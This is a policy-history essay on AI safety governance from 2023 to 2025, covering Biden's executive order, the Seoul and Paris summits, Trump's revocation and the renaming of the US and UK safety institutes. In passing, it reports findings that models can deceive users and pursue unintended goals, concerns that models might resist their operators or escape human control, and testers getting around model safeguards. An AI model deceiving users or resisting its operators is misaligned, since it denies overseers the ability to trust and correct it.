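Before the institute existed, Trump had linked public trust to adoption in 2020, and the companies had linked red-teaming to successful products and public confidence in 2023. Early on, though, the Commerce Department mostly treated safety and innovation as two goals to pursue together. In February 2024, Raimondo said that Biden wanted officials to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem" (Nextgov, *Commerce announces AI safety consortium*, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's account of the consortium's launch also describes a "simultaneous commitment" to both.

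By 21 May Raimondo was claiming that "safety fosters innovation", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The earliest dated official record that puts safety, trust, innovation and adoption together appears to be a set of slides that Kelly presented on 11 June, which NIST (2024) published. One slide lists the four words without linking them. On 31 July Kelly told CSIS how they were linked: "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." Officials may well have said this earlier in speeches, so they had worked out the full argument by the summer of 2024 at the latest.

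Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, had asked about the open letter calling for a pause in AI research and what she would say to people who thought that being safe meant slowing down. The argument let her defend safety work without conceding that it would slow AI development.

As an account of how markets work, this argument has the same weakness as the British white paper's version, because customers reward safety only where they notice the risk. Any buyer would notice the risk in Allen's example, an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames. But few buyers would hear about a government test of an unreleased model, and a company can also win trust through familiarity or good marketing. The step from adoption to innovation is easier to accept, since sales pay for research.

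Allen also raised a bigger difficulty, asking why the government needed its own testers if safety sells and companies therefore already have a reason to provide it. Kelly replied that the stakes were high and the technology was moving fast, that protecting national security was a core job of government, and that competing standards from laboratories and non-profits had created a need for a single "gold standard". These are good reasons, but hardly any of them depends on the four steps, which explain why a company should not mind the institute. Most of the case for funding it came from security and standards.

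In November 2024, when government testers from several countries met in San Francisco, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that safety work often advances the technology directly, and gave the example of research that makes AI systems easier to explain, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024). This argument does not depend on public trust. It is probably true of some research, but it doesn't apply to measures such as reporting to the government or holding back a release.

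### The phrase abroad

From the start, Biden's officials wanted other countries to adopt the American approach. They consulted 20 governments on the voluntary commitments, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK. In the order, Biden told the State Department to encourage allies to support similar voluntary commitments.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was already negotiating on AI under Japan's chairmanship, in what its members called the Hiroshima process. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order, G7 leaders announced a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Both documents use the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The code is broadly similar to the July commitments and calls for testing before release, public reports on capabilities and limits, security for model weights and ways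 to identify AI-generated content.

The phrase gained its widest support at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", without a vote. The United States had drafted the resolution and led the negotiations. The emphasis had shifted far from red-teaming for bioweapons. Member states were mainly concerned with access to AI for poorer countries, and they left out military uses. The resolution was a recommendation that both China and the United States could support, which shows how acceptable the phrase had become.

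At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the follow-up to Bletchley, leaders signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI and described the three as connected goals. The title used "innovative and inclusive" in place of "secure and trustworthy". The Bletchley signatories had discussed opportunity at length but organised the meeting around risk, while the South Korean hosts gave innovation and access as much prominence as safety.

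| Text | Date | Wording | Whom it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title | companies that signed |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | the same, in the title | mainly federal agencies |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | the same, as its stated aim | developers of advanced AI |
| UN resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | the same, with "seizing the opportunities" | all UN member states |
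| Seoul declaration | May 2024 | "safe, innovative and inclusive" | governments that signed |

Only the American order had a legal duty on developers behind it. The other texts depended on companies and governments choosing to act.

Governments at the Seoul summit also signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the founding document of the international network of safety institutes. Raimondo announced the network during the summit. The Commerce Department had already arranged to work with the institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European Union's AI Office, and the network would connect them. Raimondo said she wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The network was limited to friendly countries, whereas Biden had talked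 in his order of promoting safety principles with other countries "including our competitors".

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) again gave the purpose as the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Time listed the members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the European Union also belonged. Germany and Italy had signed the statement in Seoul but did not join at that stage, while Kenya joined without having signed it. China was not a member.

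At the meeting, non-profit groups and governments including those of the United States, South Korea and Australia announced $11 million to curb the use of AI for fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, Government Technology reported. The French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, wanted the next summit, in Paris, to treat safety as "a tool to build confidence in this technology" so that people would adopt it. This matched the first half of Kelly's argument, though the summit France went on to host was of a very different kind.

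### "Hinders AI Innovation"

By then Trump had won the presidential election. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*, an Associated Press article in Arab News, quoted Trump's complaint that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

The charge that Biden's order held back innovation looks weak if judged only by what the order required, since the reporting duty fell on a handful of very large companies and did not stop them from training or releasing anything. It looks stronger as a worry about where the order was heading. Biden had told Commerce to keep updating the technical conditions for reporting, so a later secretary could have covered far more developers, and the infrastructure guidelines were due to become mandatory. He had also imposed the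 duty under a defence statute, without a vote in Congress on AI. There was little time to measure any effect on innovation, because Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The other objection was to content, presumably the passages on equity, civil rights and perhaps labour unions. Biden had written that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity. The administration's argument that safety testing helps sales did not answer critics who thought the government should not be asking about bias, and officials did not really adapt it.

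Industry was harder to place on either side. The Associated Press reported that technology industry groups were mostly pleased with the safety institute's approach, as one would expect, since the programme was voluntary and gave companies free expert testing. Their approval of the institute does not show that they liked the reporting duty or the prospect of mandatory guidelines.

At the San Francisco meeting, Raimondo said the institute was not a regulator and was "not in the business of stifling innovation", Euronews (2024) reported. She then said: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation."

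The U.S. Department of Commerce published remarks in nearly the same words, probably from the same period, that add a further reason to support the institute. The speaker said its work "avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation from government". In July 2023 the White House had offered voluntary measures as the first step towards binding rules, but here an official recommended them to industry as a way to avoid such rules, or at least the heavy kind. The two positions are consistent if the eventual law was always going to be light, but a company that heard only the later one had little reason to expect any law.

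## January and February 2025: the US order is revoked and the Paris summit divides

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count Trump later gave in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

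He also started two reviews. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to go through everything federal agencies had done under the 78 documents, including their work on AI, and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The National Security Advisor had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to drop.

In March Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), that cites the laws on national emergencies and emergency economic powers. He likely cited them because Biden had relied on emergency powers for part of his order, probably the planned rules on foreign customers of cloud providers.

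### The order of 23 January

Trump gave his reasons three days after the revocation, in a new order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order fills less than two pages of the Federal Register (2025), and the words "safe" and "trustworthy" occur in it only where Trump cites the title of Biden's order. The only quality he called for in AI systems was that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

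In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House said Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and burdened companies "developing and deploying AI". It gave no example of a project the order had stopped or slowed. The claim about deployment is especially hard to support, because Biden's order imposed reporting duties only on developers of potentially dangerous models and owners of very large computing clusters. The fact sheet also praised Trump's first administration for issuing "the world's first AI regulatory guidance" for the private sector, so officials can't have objected to all government involvement.

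The fact sheet also credits the new order with revoking Biden's. That is a small error, since Trump had already done it on 20 January and refers in the new text to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". What he added on 23 January was a procedure for clearing up what agencies had done under it:

1. Three White House advisers, responsible for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security, would review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order.
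2. They would identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it.
3. Agency heads would suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.
4. Where that took time, agencies would meanwhile grant every exemption that the existing rules permitted.

The phrase "might be" was broad enough for the advisers to use against almost anything. But Trump left the choice to them and named only two documents himself, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. According to Government Technology, these told federal agencies how to buy and govern the AI they used and how to manage its risks. OMB had 60 days to revise them "as necessary", so agencies would still have rules for their own AI, in a form that matched the new policy.

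The advisers also had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The administration released it on 23 July, according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), one day after the deadline.

### What stayed in force

The most significant loss was the requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government. The Defense Production Act, on which Biden had based the requirement, remained in force, but the Commerce Department was no longer under a presidential order to collect the reports. The review also covered any steps the department had already taken to collect them.

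Work based on statute was much safer. Congress had ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and set up the national AI initiative before Biden took office, so neither depended on his order. Trump took his definition of AI from the initiative's statute. NIST's July 2024 guidance was more vulnerable because NIST had written it to meet Biden's deadlines, but it remained in place until someone decided to change it.

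Neither January order mentions the US AI Safety Institute. Trump did not close it or cancel its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but he revoked the order that had given its staff their tasks.

The government could not revoke the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023, which they had offered as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Read literally, the commitments would now last longer, because regulation had become less likely. But companies also had less reason to fear the consequences of breaking them, since Biden's staff had relied on government pressure to make companies keep them.

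### From "safety" to "action"

The series of summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park continued in Paris on 10 and 11 February, less than three weeks after Trump's second order. France co-chaired the meeting with India and called it the AI Action Summit. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli took "action" to mean the adoption of AI, and thought President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than focus on managing risk.

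The French had reasonable grounds for changing the agenda, including broader participation. The British had capped their meeting at 100 people representing about 30 countries, most of which had advanced AI industries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Most of the governments in Paris have no frontier developer to supervise, and they have more at stake in their citizens' access to AI and its effects on jobs and electricity use.

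The preparations also still covered safety. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, co-chairs of the working group on governance, described seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. They had taken "a broad lens" that included technical standards, ethics guidelines and safety frameworks.

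Another reason was that Macron wanted investment in French AI. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. He also promoted the country's nuclear power stations as a selling point with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's slogan about oil drilling. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a similar line and announced €50 billion of public money on top of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors.

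Macron still supported regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and DW reported that he called for less red tape while lobbying for "trustworthy AI". His AI minister, Clara Chappaz, had made the same argument from trust in San Francisco the previous November. But in his main speech, Macron described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. Caroli noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas behind EU policy since 2020.

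The French approach had drawbacks. Caroli pointed out that the summit's size made consensus much harder. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, but in Paris they launched products and none presented its framework on stage. Discussion of losing control of advanced systems took place mostly at side events, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was promoting the first International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit.

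### What the declaration asked for

Diplomats settled the summit's main document, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", before the leaders met. All EU member states had voted to endorse it by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The next day, officials circulated the text to be adopted (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The governments that refused to sign had presumably known the wording for days.

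The signatories set themselves these priorities, most of which HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes in full:

- making AI accessible, to narrow the gap between those who have digital technology and those who don't
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
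- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The declaration's second priority includes safety, contrary to a common account that the official text left it out. Caroli wrote that the concept "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". She was right that officials had played it down, but Reuters quoted the wording on the day. The priority's last three adjectives, "safe, secure and trustworthy", also appear in the title of Biden's order. The United States would not sign the declaration, but dozens of governments, including China's, did so three weeks after Trump revoked the order.

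Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) errs in the opposite direction. Its headline gives the impression that the two governments had refused a safety agreement, but safety was one of seven adjectives in one of the statement's several priorities. The practical measures that Caroli lists are a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, more work on environmental effects and a network of observatories to study jobs. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) adds an observatory for AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. None of these measures concerns the testing of advanced models. The statement kept the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" but was not binding.

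Reports differ on the number of signatories. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) counted 58 countries on the day, plus the EU and the African Union, and Caroli counted 61 countries and blocs. HCAMag later gave 64, including Australia, Singapore and the Vatican, so some governments probably signed late. By every count, Paris had at least twice as many signatories as Bletchley, which had 29 including the EU.

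### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, spoke on 11 February. Near the start, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which he called the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

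Vance's four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would look after workers. He used "gold standard" for American AI products, whereas Elizabeth Kelly of the safety institute had used it the previous July for the government's methods of testing AI.

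Vance also treated trust differently from Biden's officials, who had argued that safety creates trust and that trust leads to adoption. He said that to create trust between countries "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and don't strangle it, so in his version trust depends on governments regulating lightly.

His case against regulation had three parts, the first of which was lost growth. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. As evidence, he cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably over half of it in the United States, and credited the US share to an open regulatory environment. Light regulation may well have helped, but the United States also has deep capital markets, the leading chip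 designers and most of the largest technology companies, and he did not try to separate these causes.

He then said that small firms had to pay for endless legal advice under the EU's data protection law or risk huge fines, and that some had blocked European users altogether. He also accused the EU of policing opinion through its Digital Services Act, which covers online content. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, and none of his examples involved testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

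Vance's last point was about motive. He said the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market, and that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a good question, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more customers than a start-up can, so even a sensible rule may protect it from competition. The argument works less well against a rule written only for the largest developers. Biden's reporting duty, for example, had a general threshold far above the computing power that a graduate student or an ordinary start-up could afford.

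Vance's speech addressed safety more than its opening line suggests. He promised to "safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online. Near the end, he said safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but the focus now had to be on opportunity.

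Vance closed with a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution. Weapons like it, he said, were "dangerous in the wrong hands" and tools of liberty in the right ones. On this view, the danger of AI depends on who holds it. That covers theft, hostile states and some criminal misuse, but leaves out systems that fail or deceive their legitimate users, which had concerned both the Bletchley signatories and Biden. Vance also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and then talked about power plants and chip factories.

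American business groups liked the speech. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue (Richards 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. Macron and von der Leyen had also come to Paris to promote investment, so the European position was closer to Vance's than that praise suggests. Still, Vance left before von der Leyen spoke, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology.

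### Why two governments did not sign

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give a reason. According to Caroli, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Trump's earlier actions. The declaration's title includes both "inclusive" and "sustainable", and on 20 January he had signed an order that condemned diversity programmes and climate policy and revoked dozens of other orders. Nothing on record suggests that the United States refused because of the word "safe", so the refusal is not evidence of opposition to safety in particular.

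The British government gave reasons for not signing the declaration but never named a sentence it disagreed with. A spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told reporters only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with".

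Ministers gave Parliament little further explanation. In March, Clark said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that Britain had worked hard on the text but had failed to reach agreement on all of it. She added that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details, according to Hansard. In July, Baroness Twycross wrote to another peer on the same subject and repeated the February explanation almost word for word. Twycross (2025) also promised AI legislation that would "incentivise innovation" and "minimise burden on businesses".

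Britain's stated reasons are plausible. It had built an institute to study the national security risks of advanced AI, so a declaration that barely addressed those risks was of little use to it. The complaint about practical clarity is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had signed as host, also set out very little for governments and companies to do in practice. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

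Many people suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, and Figueiredo and Hersey reported the speculation at the time. Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, gave it some support when he welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. He also questioned how environmental promises could fit with the industry's growing need for energy. The government had given neither reason. Britain may have had security objections and also been glad not to stand apart from Washington, but the published record is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

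Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI by not signing the summit statement. The charity also published this view in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

### "Missed opportunity"

Many safety advocates, including some of the strongest supporters of regulation, disliked the declaration for roughly the reasons Britain gave. Caroli reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The United States, by contrast, reportedly refused to sign because it found too much in the declaration.

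Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that set out what the next one should discuss. He said AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Given that timetable, he thought international talks were moving too slowly on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, the security risks of AI, and its effects on jobs.

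Amodei and Vance both wanted tighter control of the chip supply chain and worried about what authoritarian governments would do with AI. Amodei also raised the risk of a system acting autonomously, and wrote that Anthropic's own research had found models that could deceive users and pursue unintended goals if developers did not train them very carefully. Vance did not address this risk in his speech.

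More than 16 frontier companies had promised to follow safety and security plans. Amodei wanted governments to "enforce the transparency of these plans." He also wanted them to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, with outside evaluators involved. Companies would still write their own plans, but the law would require transparency about them. Trump had just revoked the nearest American equivalent, Biden's requirement that companies report test results to the government.

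Vance's question about incumbents applies here. Anthropic is a leading developer, and Amodei said in the same statement that its safety plan, published in September 2023, was the first of its kind. A disclosure rule would cost Anthropic little, since it already publishes a plan, so its self-interest is real. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, because the cost would also be low for any other company that had made the same promise, and a new competitor could write a plan for far less than it would spend on training a frontier model.

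Amodei was blunter on the podcast *Hard Fork*. He told officials and company leaders to be careful what they said because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. He thought "some people are going to look like fools" for what they had said in Paris (quoted in Reece, 2025).

Some campaigners judged the summit on issues other than frontier risk. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, also asked in *AI Action Summit in Paris* whether it had been a missed opportunity, but they counted it as a gain that the sustainability of AI itself had become a subject of international politics. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, because they had achieved so little, and working through existing international bodies instead. The next summit still went ahead, in India.

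## February to December 2025: safety institutes are renamed for security and standards

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, UK technology secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His Labour government had just refused to sign the summit statement. In June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December, the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

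### Britain chooses "security"

The UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, saying it reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

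Kyle explained the new name more fully on the day, in his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that the institute's staff were scientists who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Before the speech, he told ITN in a clip reported by Brooksl that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

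Kyle's other reason was growth. He said that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, and that "security and innovation go hand in hand". British and American officials had made the same argument about safety in 2023 and 2024. Kyle also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

He then described risks that those doomsayers also warn about. He said that in 2024 models had reached PhD-level scores on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. He expected new risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction. He said losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

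In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had described AI as a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Kyle's idea of security included that threat, but he cited the International AI Safety Report and said the danger might also come "from the models themselves". He repeated the point ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks and could not safely ignore them.

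He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy may be sensible for tests of bioweapons knowledge, since a detailed report could help an attacker, but it also means that Parliament and the public have to take much of the institute's work on trust.

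On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to look at using AI in public services and scientific research. The agreement had little to do with testing, and a separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated it. Ministers wanted similar deals with other leading developers. The department that examined Anthropic's models was therefore also pursuing the company as an economic partner, although nobody has produced evidence that this influenced a test.

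### "The work won't change"

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

The institute's founding documents describe a wider scope. In November 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave a tool to analyse training data for bias as an example of the institute's work. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from that period, listed four areas: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

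By 2025 Kyle had changed the institute's remit by removing bias, a large part of the second area, from its focus. His claim that nothing would change could still be true of the staff's daily work if they had done little on bias before, and his remark to ITN suggests he thought that was the case.

In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias and discrimination, and AI assurance means ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle did not say that either programme would examine new frontier models before their release, which was the institute's purpose. The accountancy firm's biased hiring tool in the government's 2024 example ran on a frontier model.

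The institute's stated purpose also became more national. Its mission in 2023, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". In 2025, its mission was to gather evidence that would help policymakers "keep the country safe". The practical difference may be small, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens people in every country.

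The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle said in Munich that its scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He had no need to mention the subject, and it fit poorly with a name chosen to suggest hackers and criminals. His remark doesn't show how much staff time the subject received.

### The United States chooses "standards and innovation"

Lutnick announced the US change on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

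This misdescribed the institute, which had never been a regulator and whose guidance was voluntary. Lutnick may have been thinking of the reporting duty in Biden's order. He then promised that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems remained "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick promised both to uphold standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

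The department's list of tasks was more coherent than its secretary's explanation. CAISI would stay inside NIST and would:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry to develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security
- assess American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition
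- look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work for US dominance of international standards

The first two tasks and much of the fifth continue the old institute's work, while the others are largely new. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities working on it. The institute's two founding principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. In June 2025, officials kept the emphasis on science but used the word "safety" only when giving the institute's former name.

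The instruction that evaluators concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" may have mattered more than the new name. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model will resist its operators than to demonstrate that a model writes working malware. A cautious official could therefore read the phrase as a reason not to investigate whether models might resist their operators.

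### The remits compared

The table sets the offices' remits before and after their renamings side by side.

| | UK, 2023 to early 2025 | UK from February 2025 | US, 2023 to mid-2025 | US from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | misuse, societal impacts, safety and security of systems, loss of control | weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, loss of control | safety risks of advanced models, with detailed draft guidance on misuse | "demonstrable" security risks; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
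| Risks dropped or left out | – | bias and freedom of speech | – | loss of control, which the June statement does not name |
| Relations with companies | voluntary access to models | voluntary access to models | voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | voluntary agreements; "primary point of contact" for industry |
| Other work | sharing findings with governments, companies and the public | joint work with the Home Office and defence scientists | building a science of AI safety; linking institutes abroad | measuring competition with China; opposing foreign rules |
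| Power to block a release | none | none | none | none |

Neither minister gave up any legal power, because neither institute had any. Developers could refuse to take part under both the old and new arrangements. In 2024, the US institute's agreements with developers covered access to models and joint research on evaluating and reducing "safety risks", according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). By May 2026, officials had renegotiated the agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the partnerships were still going.

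### Safety work in the AI Action Plan

Those agreements had to fit the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan in January to promote American dominance in AI, and most of it concerns deregulation, data centres, exports and chips. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also contains a good deal of what Biden's officials would have called safety work, under headings about innovation and national security.

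The fullest example is testing. America's AI Action Plan said the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers, and called for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. Biden had given NIST and the Energy Department similar jobs in 2023, but the plan gave a different reason for the testing. Because American models came first, testing them would give a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

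They treated research into how models work in the same way. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", they wrote, and engineers often could not explain why a model had produced a particular answer. They proposed a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover three subjects:

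- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- control systems for AI
- robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail

Anyone worried about loss of control would want all three. The reason given for them was that the armed forces cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. That reason is sound, and it brings back most of what the phrase "demonstrable risks" seemed to exclude. The public may need different research from the military, though, because the Pentagon mainly needs to know that a model will do what its operators want, while the public also has an interest in what those operators want.

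On biosecurity, the Trump administration's plan called for stricter rules than Biden's. Biden had made it a condition of life-science grants that synthetic DNA come from suppliers who screen their orders. The plan would extend this condition to every institution with federal research funding and add checks on who the customers were. It also called for "enforcement mechanisms" in place of "voluntary attestation", under which an institution declares that it complies. This is perhaps the clearest case in the plan of Trump's officials wanting to tighten a safety rule. Few companies could object that it would hinder innovation, since it applies to laboratories and their suppliers.

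The plan's other safety measures included a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, changes to government playbooks to prepare responders for AI failures, and guidelines that agencies could use to test their own systems. Although officials had spent the previous six months denouncing regulation, the plan also recommended that regulators, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when applying existing law to AI.

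The argument that safety standards build trust and so speed adoption also survived. America's AI Action Plan described slow uptake by large organisations as the bottleneck for AI, and attributed it partly to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The same reasoning could have supported the safety institute's budget in 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly directed it under Biden.

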